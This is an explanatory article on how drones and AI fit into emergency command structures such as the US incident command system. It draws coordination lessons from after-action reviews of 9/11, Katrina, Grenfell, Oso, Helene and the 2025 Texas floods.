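# Deploying drones and AI in emergencies: lessons from failures of disaster coordination

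## How a disaster response is organised and where drones and AI fit

Emergency services use drones to search for missing people, map floods and photograph damaged buildings. Here, a drone means a small uncrewed aircraft and its ground equipment, which technical papers call a UAS or sUAS, short for (small) uncrewed aircraft system. Most drones are semi-autonomous, meaning they can do part of a task, such as flying a programmed route, without moment-to-moment human control. Artificial intelligence (AI) is used mainly after the flight, to search the pictures for people or damage, and lately also before it, to draft the plan.

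A drone crew that arrives at a flood joins firefighters, police, medics, helicopter pilots and engineers who may work for a dozen employers. Somebody has to decide where the drone goes and which aircraft must keep clear of it, and the pictures are of little use unless they reach someone who can send a boat. Countries have standing arrangements for coordinating this work, and much of the published work on disaster drones assumes the American system.

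### The incident command system

The incident command system (ICS) is the standard US structure for running an emergency response, with one chain of command and fixed roles. The Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA) trains responders to use it. FEMA's *Incident Command System (ICS) Training Reference Guide* (2023) traces ICS to the 1970s, when local, state and federal agencies built a common system for firefighting in California. After a presidential directive in 2003, the federal government made ICS part of the National Incident Management System (NIMS), a nationwide set of terms and procedures for anything from a traffic accident to a major disaster.

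Researchers disagree about how well ICS works in the largest disasters, but it remains in force. The Department of the Interior's *Emergency Management Policy Bulletin 2026-01* (2026) cites the law requiring the department to use NIMS. In its May 2026 report on the agency's future, the FEMA Review Council would keep the NIMS standards, according to NSDA's *FEMA Review Council Releases Report* (2026), a summary for local special districts.

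The incident commander is the person with overall authority over the response at the scene. A senior official of the jurisdiction delegates that authority and sets the broad aim. The commander turns the aim into objectives and approves an incident action plan, which sets out who does what during the next operational period, commonly 12 or 24 hours. Four sections do the rest:

- Operations directs the crews and equipment in the field.
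- Planning collects and checks information, draws the maps, tracks who and what is on the incident, and assembles the action plan.
- Logistics obtains supplies, vehicles, radios, food and medical care for the responders themselves.
- Finance and administration records hours and costs, and handles contracts and claims.

The commander opens a section only when the incident needs one. Until then, the work stays with the person one level up, so at a small incident the commander does the planning personally. The same rule applies to new kinds of work. If nobody takes charge of drone imagery, the work falls to a supervisor who already has other duties.

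Each person at an incident reports to only one supervisor, a principle called unity of command. It restricts who can give orders, but people can still share information with anyone. For example, the planning section chief may ask a drone pilot what the camera shows, but an order to fly to the next street has to come down the pilot's own chain of command.

Span of control is the number of people who report directly to one supervisor. FEMA's training page *NIMS Management Characteristic* gives five subordinates per supervisor as the optimum, and a companion page, *NIMS Management*, gives a range of three to seven. The 1:5 ratio is a guideline that can change with the type of incident, the task, the hazards and the distances between people. A supervisor with too many subordinates appoints others to manage part of the group. For example, a supervisor of eight drone crews spread along a river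 would have reason to do this.

The operations section chief usually directs a single helicopter personally. If flying becomes more complicated, the chief may set up an air operations branch, whose director writes the air part of the action plan. An air support group runs the landing sites, fuel and maintenance. When helicopters and aeroplanes share the airspace, an air tactical group supervisor coordinates them from an aircraft overhead. FEMA also puts this supervisor in charge of the small drones assigned to the incident.

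Real responses often leave some positions on this chart unfilled. Outside wildland firefighting, few people are qualified as air operations branch directors, and many responses with aircraft have only group supervisors. In *Disaster Preparedness and Response Using UAS* (2022), ASSURE, a university consortium that researches drones for the US aviation regulator, assigns many of the duties to one person, the "air boss". The air boss studies the airspace in advance, sets boundaries for each drone team and has the final say over how the drones fly. Any crew member may still stop a flight for safety reasons by calling "knock-it-off".

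### Several agencies and one picture

A single agency rarely has sole authority over a large incident. Under unified command, several agencies with legal authority set objectives jointly. In FEMA's example, an oil tanker hits a pier and leaks, and the command could consist of the Coast Guard, the state environment department, a city representative and the ship's owner. Together they act as the incident commander and direct a single staff, while each keeps its own legal powers. An agency that only lends people or equipment is not part of the command, and its representative works through a liaison officer. A volunteer or university drone team would therefore normally take part without a share in command.

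The emergency operations centre is an off-scene facility where staff from many agencies support the incident commander with resources, information and policy decisions. They also keep public services running in the rest of the community. In most places the centre does not routinely command anyone at the scene, but it may run shelters so that the commander can concentrate on the incident, and it may direct crews itself in a snow emergency that has no incident command.

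The common operating picture connects the scene to the centre. It is a shared display or account of the situation on which different agencies act, and it may be a live map or a written report. Staff continuously update it with the information people need to plan the next period and judge progress, and they do not normally open the full version to the press or the public. ASSURE's *Disaster Preparedness and Emergency Response Phase III* (2025) reviewed software that agencies use for this purpose, including search and rescue tools, and found that all of it relies on geographic information systems, which tie each piece of data to a place on a map. Drone pictures suit such a system well if they have accurate locations.

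The United Kingdom organises emergency command into three levels. A strategic commander ("gold") sets the aim and the limits, a tactical commander ("silver") turns them into a plan, and an operational commander ("bronze") directs crews at the scene. Police, fire and ambulance services each have their own commanders at these levels, who meet in coordinating groups but do not give orders to one another's staff. A police drone crew therefore answers to a police commander even when the fire service has asked for the search.

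### From the riverbank to a flight and back

Suppose floodwater has cut off a stretch of riverbank, so a search team cannot reach it on foot. Under ICS the team answers to a division supervisor, who is responsible for one geographic area, perhaps everything south of the river. The supervisor asks the operations section chief to have the bank searched from the air. The chief weighs this against other requests for the same aircraft, and can approve a quick change to the current action plan without waiting for the next one. If the incident has no drone crew, the logistics section orders one. ICS treats the aircraft and its crew as a single resource with its own supervisor.

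The crew then has to coordinate its flights with the other aircraft. The air tactical group supervisor, or whoever is doing that job, keeps aircraft apart by altitude, area, time or radio contact, which is called deconfliction.

Command at the scene does not override aviation law. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), the US regulator, requires a waiver for some flights outside its standard rules for small drones, such as flights beyond the pilot's sight. In 2021 the FAA aimed to decide on waivers within 90 days, which is far too slow for a flood. Responders can use a faster route called the special governmental interest process. According to ASSURE, a pilot who already holds an FAA certificate or authorisation sends an emergency form to an FAA support centre, and the FAA approves the flight by amending the existing permission.

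Responders may also want to keep other aircraft away. A temporary flight restriction is an FAA order limiting who may fly in a given area for a given time. Section 91.137 of title 14 of the Code of Federal Regulations permits one near a disaster for three purposes: to protect people and property from a hazard on the ground, to provide a safe environment for relief aircraft, and to prevent dangerous crowding by sightseeing aircraft. The FAA publishes the restriction as a notice to pilots that names the area and the hazard. *Chapter 20. Temporary Flight Restrictions (TFRs)*, part of the FAA's instructions to air traffic staff, requires a situation serious enough to warrant regulation, and the FAA lists a separate statute for restrictions on uncrewed aircraft. The air tactical group supervisor determines whether the incident needs a restriction and how large it should be, then requests it, but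 only the FAA can impose it. The restriction reduces traffic, but the aircraft that remain inside the area still need deconfliction.

After a drone flight, staff have to turn the pictures into something decision-makers can use. FEMA calls unprocessed material "data" and calls it "information" only after staff have checked it for accuracy and relevance. A unit in the planning section does much of this work, often with mapping specialists. To limit the volume, decision-makers name their "essential elements of information" in advance. For each one, they record what they want to know, which decision it supports, who makes that decision, who collects the material and how often. FEMA uses every responder's boot size as an example of something staff could collect, verify and report even though no decision depends on it. For the riverbank, decision-makers might want to know whether anyone is stranded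 between the road bridge and the weir. The division supervisor needs the answer to decide whether to send a boat, and the drone crew collects it once, before dark.

A drone pilot who sees somebody waving should not wait for the report to go through planning staff. The crew radios its supervisor and the boat goes out. The slower route through planning matters more when the pictures show nobody. Planning staff then mark the bank as searched on the common operating picture, the operations chief moves the team elsewhere, and the emergency operations centre may pass the result to neighbouring counties. If the drone missed someone, the error can stay on the map for days, whereas a false alarm ends when the boat crew reaches the spot and finds a log.

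### What the machines do themselves

A system described as "semi-autonomous" could be automated at one or more points in this sequence. It helps to separate three kinds of automation: automated flight moves the aircraft, automated interpretation turns pictures into findings, and automated decision-making selects what people or machines do next.

| What the system does | Kind of automation | What a person still does |
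|---|---|---|
| Holds position in wind | Flight | Chooses the spot and points the camera |
| Flies a programmed grid | Flight | Draws the area, sets the height, watches for other aircraft |
| Returns home when the radio link fails | Flight | Sets the return height before take-off |
| Marks possible people or damage in images | Interpretation | Checks the marks and the areas without any |
| Drafts a plan or a flight request | Decision, in part | Approves, changes or rejects the draft |

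Holding position is the simplest. The autopilot compares satellite and motion-sensor readings with the chosen point and corrects the motors many times a second. For a grid, the operator outlines an area on a screen and the software fills it with parallel lines. From height $h$, a camera with a viewing angle $\theta$ covers a strip $2h\tan(\theta/2)$ wide, which is about 84 metres for a height of 60 metres and an angle of 70 degrees. Neighbouring strips have to overlap so that software can stitch the photographs into an orthomosaic, a map made from many overhead pictures in which every pixel has a location. With an overlap of 70 per cent, the lines are about 25 metres apart, and a bank 100 metres deep takes four or five passes. The routine for returning home begins when the pilot can no longer intervene. A basic version climbs to the preset height and flies straight back to the launch point,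 even if a helicopter has moved into its path.

ASSURE's plan for an exercise on a hurricane near New Orleans combines these modes of flight. One small drone flies on a tether to relay communications. Pilots fly two more by hand where search teams and building inspectors ask, and a fourth follows preset routes to map the floodwater. All four send video to the operations centre, whose staff can ask for a change of route. Such a centre does not normally command field crews, so in a real response, responders would have to agree beforehand whose requests the pilots follow.

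Interpreting images does not require an aircraft. Developers train a detection model on images that people have labelled with the correct answers. The model then draws boxes around possible detections in new photographs and gives each box a score. The operator sets the minimum score for a box to appear. With a lower threshold, the model finds more people but also mistakes more rocks and tree stumps for people. In damage assessment, the model instead sorts buildings or roads into damage categories to guide rescue and aid.

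Automated decision-making is the least developed of the three. *Agentic AI for Safety-critical Multi-drone Systems* (Merritt, Jarabo-Peñas et al., 2026) describes a prototype in which an operator gives an instruction in ordinary language to a group of AI agents, each built on a large language model. One agent breaks the instruction into tasks. Another finds the place on a map that also shows the live positions of drones and responders. A third picks a suitable drone and prepares its movement, but the drone does not fly until the operator has previewed and confirmed the action. Conventional software with predictable results handles the geometry and flight control. The system has controlled ground and air vehicles live, but the paper gives no error rates, so it is stronger evidence for the design than for its performance.

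ASSURE considered a similar step for air operations, an "Automated Air Boss" that would write and submit airspace requests for pilots and help to keep aircraft apart. It also describes groups of drones whose search patterns adjust automatically to incoming data. These searches combine all three kinds, because a detection changes the route and the aircraft follows the new route before anyone has looked at the image.

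ASSURE says all such tools must work within the ICS hierarchy. In practice, this means the software has no authority of its own. It can draft the riverbank search, fly it and mark the pictures, but a supervisor is still responsible for each of those tasks. If nobody has assigned a supervisor, the next person up the chain is responsible.

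## What went wrong in past disasters

After a large disaster, the agencies involved usually write or commission an after-action review, a formal account of what worked and what failed. The worst disasters also lead to public inquiries. Most of these documents contain little about drones, but they show how information did or did not get from the people who had it to the people who needed it. In New York in 2001 and London in 2017, police helicopter crews had a view of a burning tower that the fire commanders below did not have, and drone crews today are often in the same position.

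### The World Trade Center, 2001

The New York fire department led the rescue in the World Trade Center towers on 11 September 2001. Its most senior officer, the Chief of Department, commanded from a post across the street. Other chiefs sent firefighters up the stairs from the tower lobbies, where they could reach the alarm and lift controls. The fires were about 300 metres above the lobbies. Police helicopter crews could see the upper floors, and the 9/11 Commission, the national inquiry into the attacks, documented what the crews reported and when.

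| Time | Police helicopters | Fire department |
|---|---|---|
| 9:51 | A pilot warns that large pieces of the South Tower look ready to fall | Chiefs at the scene do not receive the warning |
| 9:59 | A pilot reports the collapse of the South Tower and advises everyone nearby to leave | A fire boat reports the collapse to dispatchers |
| 10:00 | | A chief orders firefighters out of the North Tower without knowing that the South Tower has fallen |
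| 10:04 | Crew report that the top 15 storeys of the North Tower are glowing red and might collapse | |
| 10:08 | A pilot doubts that the North Tower will last much longer | |
| 10:15 | Crew again question the tower's condition | The Chief of Department confirms the first collapse and repeats the order to leave |
| 10:28 | The North Tower collapses | |

The police and fire departments ran separate command posts. McKinsey, the consulting firm that reviewed the response for the fire department, found no senior police chief at the fire department's post and very little contact between the two sets of commanders. The fire chiefs in the lobbies had no access to the helicopter reports or to television, so people watching at home knew more about the outside of the building than the chiefs did.

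The fire department also missed a report from one of its own boats. The boat, on the Hudson River, immediately announced the collapse on a dispatch channel. To the Commission's knowledge, nobody at the scene heard it, because the collapse had forced the chiefs to abandon every fire command post, including the van that handled field communications.

Most of the orders to leave the North Tower did not mention that the South Tower had fallen. Some firefighters heard no order because the radios worked badly in tall buildings, too many people were using one channel, or the firefighters were listening to a different one. Others heard it but stayed to help people who could not walk, waited for colleagues or sat down to rest. About five companies had reached the lobby by 10:24 and stood there for more than a minute because no chief was present to direct them. Some of those firefighters died as they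 left the building. Several survivors believed that they and others would have moved faster if they had known about the South Tower's collapse.

Police rescue teams in the same tower received a clearer message. The officer at their command post had watched the South Tower fall and said so when ordering them out. The police also had stronger radios and fewer radio users, all on the right channel. A team on the 31st floor found the news so hard to believe that it asked the officer to repeat it. The police did not always have enough authority with firefighters to get them to leave. When the team told firefighters to evacuate on its way down, some did not respond, and one firefighter later said he was not going to take an evacuation instruction from a police officer that morning.

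Another message became less accurate each time someone passed it on. At about 9:37, a caller told an emergency operator that a floor numbered in the nineties was collapsing. The operator recorded this incorrectly, and a police dispatcher distorted it further. Fifteen minutes after the call, officers at the site heard that the 106th floor was crumbling.

The 9/11 Commission warned against overstating the effect of the missing helicopter reports, which many people have blamed for the firefighters' deaths. Before the South Tower collapsed, no helicopter crew predicted that either tower would fall, and no police officers began leaving the complex. The fire department lost 343 people and the police department 23, but this difference doesn't prove that the missing reports killed the firefighters, because most of the police were working outside the towers.

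### Hurricane Katrina, 2005

In New Orleans after Hurricane Katrina, agencies set up many command posts without connecting them. *Lessons We Don't Learn* (Donahue and Tuohy, 2006) quotes the White House's own review, which found that federal command centres had unclear and often overlapping roles. Staff at the joint field office, where federal agencies were supposed to coordinate, often lacked a working knowledge of the national system or even a basic understanding of the Incident Command System (ICS).

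A fire chief who worked in the city told Donahue and Tuohy that "you couldn't go two blocks without running into somebody's incident command post". The staff at each post knew about their own crews and streets. Somebody needed to combine that knowledge and divide the work. Everyone assumed that a larger structure would form to do this, but nobody knew how to create one. The incident managers whom Donahue and Tuohy interviewed said that agencies in such conditions duplicate one another's work or pursue conflicting aims. The storm had also destroyed much of the region's communications network, so staff at different posts could not easily have found each other by phone.

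The Coast Guard did much better. The US Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, reported in 2006 that the service had rescued or evacuated more than 33,500 people. The auditors partly credited its tradition of letting people on the scene act without waiting for detailed orders. They also credited standard training and maintenance, which allowed the service to mix crews and aircraft from different stations. Delegation worked among people who had learned the same procedures and did this job all year.

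### Grenfell Tower, 2017

On 14 June 2017, fire spread up the outside of Grenfell Tower, a 24-storey block of flats in west London, and killed 72 people. The London Fire Brigade initially kept to its usual advice for tall buildings that residents should stay in their flats unless fire or smoke reached them. That advice relies on walls and floors containing a fire in the flat where it starts.

The Grenfell Tower Inquiry's first report, published in 2019, found that the fire service's incident commanders did not have access to pictures from the police helicopter. The helicopter could transmit video to the ground, but the link used an encryption setting that the fire service's equipment could not read. The inquiry recommended that police helicopters default to an encryption setting shared by all the emergency services when attending incidents that involve other services.

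Commanders also did not reliably receive information from inside the building. Residents were phoning the control room to describe smoke and fire in their flats, but the brigade had no systematic way to tell the officer in charge how many calls were coming in or from where. Crews coming down the stairs knew which flats they had reached, but much of that information did not get to the commanders. The inquiry concluded that commanders could and should have decided to evacuate between 1:30 and 1:50 a.m., and that doing so would probably have saved lives. The advice to stay put remained in force at the scene until 2:47 a.m.

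The encryption setting alone does not explain that delay. The fire was visible from the street, and the inquiry also criticised commanders' training, which had not taught them to recognise when a building needed evacuating. The pictures might have helped a commander who was already considering evacuation. Unlike in New York, the two services in London had a link designed to share such pictures, but a wrong default setting made it useless.

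### The Oso landslide, 2014

A hillside near Oso, in Washington State, collapsed on 22 March 2014, burying a neighbourhood and killing 43 people. The response involved 119 agencies and more than 1,000 responders. According to Abbas and Miller's *Exploring communication inefficiencies in disaster response* (2025), it suffered from confusion over jurisdiction, a poor overall understanding of the situation, and agencies that used the Incident Command System (ICS) in different ways or had little experience of it.

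These faults combined when agencies needed to request help. They had no standard procedure for requesting equipment and people, and without good information about the site, they struggled to work out what they needed. State and local authorities asked for federal help late, so federal resources were underused. Some agencies were also reluctant to work with others. Even when no message is lost, a federal team with a useful aircraft can wait for a request from a county official who does not know the team exists.

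### Hurricane Helene, 2024

Hurricane Helene struck Florida in September 2024 and moved inland to North Carolina, where floods and landslides killed at least 107 people. The state's emergency management agency commissioned McChrystal Group's *Hurricane Helene After Action Review* (2025). The consultants held 65 interviews and sent a survey to about 100 responders, 85 per cent of whom answered.

The storm cut internet and mobile phone service, severed fibre-optic cables and disabled many radio towers. The state's backup radio network could not carry the extra traffic, and some county managers waited more than an hour to send or request information. Satellite internet terminals worked well where responders had them, but some arrived several days into the blackout. State officials therefore had the least information about the counties most in need when they had to decide where to send help.

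Agencies also disagreed about who was responsible for what. The emergency management agency had updated the state's emergency plan in 2023 and 2024, but the governor's office had not given final approval. Some agencies' delegates to the emergency operations centre had no power to make urgent decisions, including those about water supply. In the survey, 54 per cent of respondents disagreed or were neutral when asked whether key decisions came in time. That figure could overstate the discontent, since a neutral answer may only mean that the respondent did not know.

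Search teams recorded their work on two separate mapping systems, and the state had no single list of missing people. Crews reported that teams had checked some homes three or four times. Each repeat check put a crew in danger and kept it from people nobody had reached. McChrystal Group still counted search and rescue among the response's successes and credited it with protecting many lives. Aircraft also nearly collided, which is a separate airspace problem.

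Staff at the operations centres could not check information as fast as it arrived. There were nearly ten times as many requests for supplies as in earlier disasters, and the state had introduced new software for handling them only months before. The software sometimes marked a request as fulfilled when the goods were late, had gone elsewhere or never came. People used personal contacts to find out what had happened to their orders. One respondent complained that a "hyper-focus on complete, verified data" had made the shortage of staff much worse.

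### How often the same faults appear

Five well-known disasters make a poor sample, because people remember them for what went wrong. Kedia, Ratcliff and colleagues (2020), most of them at the Johns Hopkins University Applied Physics Laboratory, took a more systematic approach in *Technologies Enabling Situational Awareness During Disaster Response*. They wanted to know which technologies help responders notice and understand the critical information about an incident, and where responders still lack this situational awareness.

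The researchers found 1,459 articles and 36 after-action reviews, and kept 282 articles and 20 reviews after removing duplicates and documents that did not meet their criteria. They recorded every "gap" explicitly described in these documents, meaning a missing or inadequate technology, process, system or piece of knowledge. They sorted the gaps into ten categories, and a document could count towards several.

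| Category of gap | After-action reviews (of 20) | Research articles (of 282) |
|---|---|---|
| Communications and connectivity | 95% | 21% |
| Analysis and visualisation | 35% | 17% |
| Interoperability and sensors | 35% | 16% |

There were only 20 reviews, so 95 per cent is 19 documents and 35 per cent is seven, but the two columns still differ strikingly in the first row. Data analysis was the most common type of technology in the articles, appearing in 52 per cent of them, but only 15 per cent of the reviews described using it. Researchers were mainly writing about better ways to process data, while responders were struggling to send and receive it. Of the technologies in the articles, 79 per cent had got no further than a pilot or proof of concept.

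The counts cannot show that communications cause more trouble than unclear command, for three reasons. Part of the difference comes from the purpose of the documents, since an article about a new algorithm has less reason to mention a broken radio mast than a review of a hurricane does. Only one person coded each full text, so nobody checked that person's judgement. Kedia and colleagues also acknowledge that their search terms, which concerned technology, could have missed failures of policy and training.

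Donahue and Tuohy also identified command as a problem, but used a less formal method. They read reviews of major incidents without coding them, then asked eleven experienced incident managers which problems they saw every time. Several immediately named unclear, conflicting or isolated command structures, and the whole group agreed. The managers also doubted that communications problems were mainly due to equipment. They thought suitable equipment already existed, but agencies were unwilling to agree on a shared system and use it properly. This explanation fits Grenfell fairly well, but it fits Helene less well because many responders there had no working network.

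The coded study found similar gaps in different years but had too little data to tell whether agencies had resolved any of them. Similar complaints in 2005 and 2018 may come from different agencies, or from the same agency facing a much larger storm. *Ready for the Next Storm*, a companion report (Lambert, Rose and colleagues, 2021), states that none of the gaps closed over time, but the coded study does not establish this.

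### What the failures require of a new tool

These failures suggest some requirements for any drone or AI system used in an emergency response, but no inquiry has tested those requirements as a set.

| Recurrent failure | Where it happened | Requirement for a drone or AI tool |
|---|---|---|
| The agency that sees the danger cannot tell the agency at risk | World Trade Center, Grenfell | Other agencies can open the output on their own equipment, and someone has tested this beforehand |
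| Phone and data networks fail | Katrina, Helene | The tool works offline, and the crew has another way to deliver urgent findings |
| Nobody knows who decides | Katrina, Oso | Each flight and each AI result has a named person who may request it and a named person who acts on it |
| Relaying a message changes its content | World Trade Center | Every finding keeps its location, time and original image |
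| Teams keep separate records | Helene | Search results go onto the one map that the incident uses |
| Staff cannot check all the incoming material | Helene | The agency provides enough people to check the output before it turns the tool on |
| Users meet the software for the first time during a disaster | Helene | Crews and recipients practise with it together in advance |

The requirements concern people and agreements as much as software, so a drone with an excellent camera could meet none of them. When Lambert and colleagues compiled the lessons in past reviews, they found that agencies often had no written procedure for a new type of data, so staff did not know how to interpret it or how far to trust it. Staff are likely to have the same difficulty with a map on which an AI model has coloured some houses red.

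Requirements can also conflict, especially when staff have to choose between checking information and sending it quickly. Lambert and colleagues describe such a conflict during the 2016 wildfire in Gatlinburg, Tennessee. At about 8:30 p.m., state officials decided to evacuate the city and planned to text every mobile phone there. An information officer took down the wording by telephone and, as agency policy required, tried to verify it before sending. The fire then cut power and phone connections, and the message never went out. Fourteen people died in the city and the surrounding county.

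The officer's rule was sensible, because a false evacuation order can put people on dangerous roads, but it didn't cover what to do if checking became impossible. The same problem arises when an AI system reports a person in floodwater and the reviewer loses the connection. Agencies need to decide in advance which findings can be sent out labeled as unchecked and which must wait for review.

### Is a single command structure the remedy?

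The 9/11 Commission called for more command structure, recommending that agencies across the United States adopt the Incident Command System (ICS), with unified command for joint responses. The response at the Pentagon, which another hijacked aircraft struck that same morning, offered evidence for this approach. The Arlington County Fire Department established command four minutes after the crash. Its commander could see the crash site from the command post and at 9:55 ordered everyone away from the damaged section. Part of the building collapsed two minutes later, and no responder was hurt.

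The 9/11 Commission attributed the success of the Pentagon response to strong relationships and trust among the responders, a regional approach to emergencies, and the Incident Command System (ICS). Many of the agencies had worked and trained together. The job was also easier than in New York because responders had a single site, close to the ground, that was relatively easy to secure. It is therefore hard to say how much ICS contributed.

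Some researchers think that coordination depends mostly on relationships between responders. In *A Critical Evaluation of the Incident Command System and NIMS*, Buck, Trainor and Aguirre (2006) examined how federal urban search and rescue teams used the Incident Command System (ICS) in nine disasters. They concluded that ICS works best when the people using it already form a community, when the task is routine for them, and when few new groups or unplanned activities emerge. Large disasters usually lack these conditions, because volunteers turn up, neighbours organise searches, and agencies work beside people they have never met.

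Abbas and Miller interviewed 15 senior emergency and health managers in New Zealand and at the United Nations. The managers considered personal relationships so important that a good one could sometimes replace a formal agreement. One argued that emergency plans are useful mainly because people get to know each other while writing them. These are opinions, and senior managers may overrate a method that depends on people like themselves. A personal contact is also of little use when that person is off shift.

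Improvised networks can achieve a lot. On 11 September 2001, ferries, tugs and private boats evacuated several hundred thousand people from Lower Manhattan. Sociologists James Kendra and Tricia Wachtendorf found that boat operators and the Coast Guard organised the evacuation as they went, without a plan for an operation of that size. But the operators knew the harbour and often each other, and they had working marine radios. Moving passengers across a river also needs less central control than sending search teams into an unstable building, where two crews can endanger each other.

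Defenders of ICS reply that agencies often fail to apply it properly. The managers in Donahue and Tuohy's group accepted that everyone uses ICS, but complained that each profession trains separately and practises its own version. If defenders are right, the remedy is better common training. Wildland firefighting in the United States supports their argument. Crews and managers from distant states routinely work together under ICS, and they rely on national qualifications so that a supervisor knows what a stranger can do.

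ICS is also less rigid in practice than its chart suggests. Bigley and Roberts (2001), in *The Incident Command System*, studied a large California fire department that used ICS every day. They found that commanders built the structure up and took it apart as the incident changed, and that crews could improvise within agreed limits. However, a single fire department is arguably the kind of community where ICS ought to work.

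The main disagreement is over whether shared training can replace acquaintance when a disaster draws in many professions. Wildland firefighting suggests that it can within one profession, where people practise the Incident Command System (ICS) every season. The Oso landslide and Hurricane Katrina show that having ICS on paper is not enough. But so many responders lacked the training that these cases cannot show that well-trained strangers would have failed. To settle the question, researchers would need to compare similar disasters in which agencies differed in how much training they had and how well they knew one another. Such disasters are rare, and researchers cannot assign them at random.

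*Coordination and Cooperation* (Strickland, 2023), a master's thesis at the Naval Postgraduate School, compares the federal responses to Hurricane Harvey and to the resettlement of Afghan refugees with the 2010 rescue of trapped miners in Chile. In the American cases, existing structures hindered collaboration, and during Harvey people had to do jobs that did not match their skills. The Chilean rescuers formed teams quickly and let people at every level make decisions. Though critical of present arrangements, Strickland recommended standard processes for future responses, combined with more delegation of authority. Three such different events cannot show which structure is best, but this combination resembles what the auditors praised in the Coast Guard, which trained all its crews in the same way and then gave them freedom to act.

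A visiting drone team is a group of strangers with unfamiliar equipment. It needs a place in the command structure, so that someone knows it is flying, and a commander who has seen its pictures before and knows what they can and cannot show. A joint exercise can provide both, and it is better to learn there than during a flood that the commander does not trust the map.

### What a review can prove

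Reviews are strongest when they reconstruct events from records made at the time. McKinsey's consultants examined about 60 hours of communications tapes, dispatch records and interviews. From such material, investigators can establish that a pilot sent a warning at 10:08 and that the fire chiefs had no way to hear it. They can also find the specific fault, such as the encryption setting at Grenfell, so the agency knows what to repair.

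Proving what would have happened otherwise is much harder. For the helicopter reports to have saved a firefighter in the North Tower, a chief would have had to receive them, believe them and give a more urgent order. The firefighter would then have had to hear the order, obey it and get down the stairs in time. One senior fire chief who knew that the South Tower had fallen still argued strongly that the North Tower would stand, because the aircraft had not hit it on a corner. The Commission decided that there were too many variables to responsibly quantify the consequences of poor coordination between the two departments.

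Hindsight also makes the important message look more obvious than it was. Investigators know which tower fell and when, so they can pick out the relevant warning from hours of radio traffic. At 9:50 that morning, almost nobody expected a total collapse. The report that the 106th floor was crumbling reached officers at nearly the same moment as the pilot's warning, and they had no quick way to tell which was more accurate. A commander with a drone feed would have more evidence, but also more to sort through, and would still not know the outcome.

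The choice of incidents also biases the evidence, because agencies tend to review disasters that were large or went badly. If two services fail to share information and nobody is harmed, there may be no investigation. Reviews can therefore show that poor coordination is common in bad outcomes, but not how often poor coordination leads to a bad outcome. To estimate that, researchers would also need to count the incidents in which coordination was just as poor but the response succeeded.

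Finally, it matters who writes and approves a review. North Carolina's emergency management agency paid for the Helene review, and its leaders affirmed the findings at a workshop before the consultants completed the report. The findings may still be accurate, and many are uncomfortable for the agency. But most of the evidence came from interviews and a survey, and the consultants left out individual responses to protect anonymity, so readers cannot check details such as how many crews searched the same house, or when.

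Drones could make some coordination failures easier to investigate, because the aircraft and its software can record when a crew took a picture and when somebody opened it. An agency that keeps those records can check whether a picture reached the commander in time. To learn whether the picture changed a decision, the agency also has to ask the commander to write down a plan before looking at the picture.

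## Choosing jobs that drones and AI can do usefully

Once decision-makers have named the information they need, a planner has to choose a way to get it while it is still useful. A helicopter, a satellite or a person on foot may provide it sooner than a drone.

Drone images show more detail than satellite images. *Deploying Rapid Damage Assessments from sUAS Imagery for Disaster Response* (Manzini, Perali and Murphy, 2025) reports that a pixel covers a width of 2 to 5 centimetres on the ground in drone images and 30 to 50 centimetres in satellite images. A satellite image can show that a roof is gone, while a good drone image can show individual tiles.

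But a drone covers little ground. With flight lines 25 metres apart, as in the riverbank search described earlier, a drone flying at 10 metres a second maps 250 square metres every second. Grist, an environmental news outlet, puts the average flight of a US Forest Service drone at about 15 minutes. In that time, the drone can map at most 0.23 square kilometres, so a flooded town of 20 square kilometres would need about 90 flights. The crew could cover more ground by flying higher, but the pictures would be less detailed.

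Crewed aircraft cover far more ground than drones. After the remains of Hurricane Debby flooded Tioga County, Pennsylvania, in 2024, the state had a crewed aircraft photograph the area in one flight. *Challenges and Research Directions* (Manzini, Perali and colleagues, 2025) reports that the flight collected 136.5 gigapixels of imagery, with each pixel 9 to 11 centimetres wide on the ground. That is enough to cover more than 1,000 square kilometres if none of the pictures overlapped. Three drone flights over Florida after Hurricanes Debby and Helene produced 3.6 gigapixels in total.

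The planner also has to allow for travel time. After Hurricane Ian in 2022, drone crews routinely travelled for at least an hour from their base to the job, so a police officer already in the street could have answered some questions sooner. The table gives rules of thumb, which may not hold in bad weather or when an aircraft is already overhead.

| Question | Useful for | Try first |
|---|---|---|
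| Is someone on that roof? | Minutes | Whoever is nearest, including a drone crew |
| Which districts are under water? | Hours to a day | Satellite or crewed aircraft |
| Which roofs in this neighbourhood have gone? | A day or two | Drone |
| Is anyone inside this house? | Minutes to hours | A search team, or a drone if entry is unsafe or slow |
| Is the burnt ground still hot? | Until the crew leaves | Drone with a heat camera, then a person to confirm |

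### Search and reconnaissance in the Texas floods

When flash floods struck central Texas on 4 July 2025, a woman in San Angelo clung to the roof of a house as the water rose almost to the gutters. A drone crew from the Texas Parks and Wildlife Department confirmed where she was, attached a delivery mechanism to the drone and flew her a life jacket. The crew kept watch while she put it on and waited for the rescue boats. Magill (2025) reports in *Drones Deliver Hope* that the department had tested the mechanism but had never used it in a disaster.

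The job suited a drone well because the crew knew where the woman was, the load was light, and boats were coming to finish the rescue.

At Camp Mystic, a girls' camp where about 27 campers and counsellors died that day, commanders did not know how bad the damage was, and false reports of possible survivors were circulating. Later that morning, a helicopter dropped off a drone pilot and a boat operator. According to Matthew Bridgefarmer, who supervises the department's drone programme, the pilot's live video helped commanders move crews to places where they could do more good.

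In San Angelo, one woman is known to have received a life jacket, but nobody can tell whether she would have survived without it. The Camp Mystic account comes from one participant, who gave Magill no figures for the crews moved, the time saved or the people they went on to rescue. Bridgefarmer acknowledged that his pilots may never "throw up numbers" of lives saved, but was sure they contribute by clearing areas and informing commanders. That is plausible, since crews waste time searching places where nobody is left. Investigators could test it by checking dispatch records for where the crews went next and whether they found anyone.

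Texas also used an MQ-9 Reaper, a military aircraft far larger than the drones discussed here, to get an overview of the flooding. A summary accompanying Ewing's article, *Military Drones Support Lone Star State Flood Recovery*, credits the aircraft with supporting 525 rescues or evacuations. "Supporting" could mean anything from finding a stranded family to filming a rescue already under way, so we can't tell from this figure how many people the aircraft helped to save.

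### Mapping, from Katrina to Ian

Robin Murphy, an engineer at Texas A&M University, led the first use of small drones to assess a disaster, after Hurricane Katrina in 2005. Manzini and colleagues later counted at least 16 disasters with documented drone operations. Twelve were hurricanes, and the others included a volcanic eruption in Hawaii and the collapse of a block of flats in Surfside, Florida. All 16 were in the United States, which may partly reflect where researchers wrote up their work.

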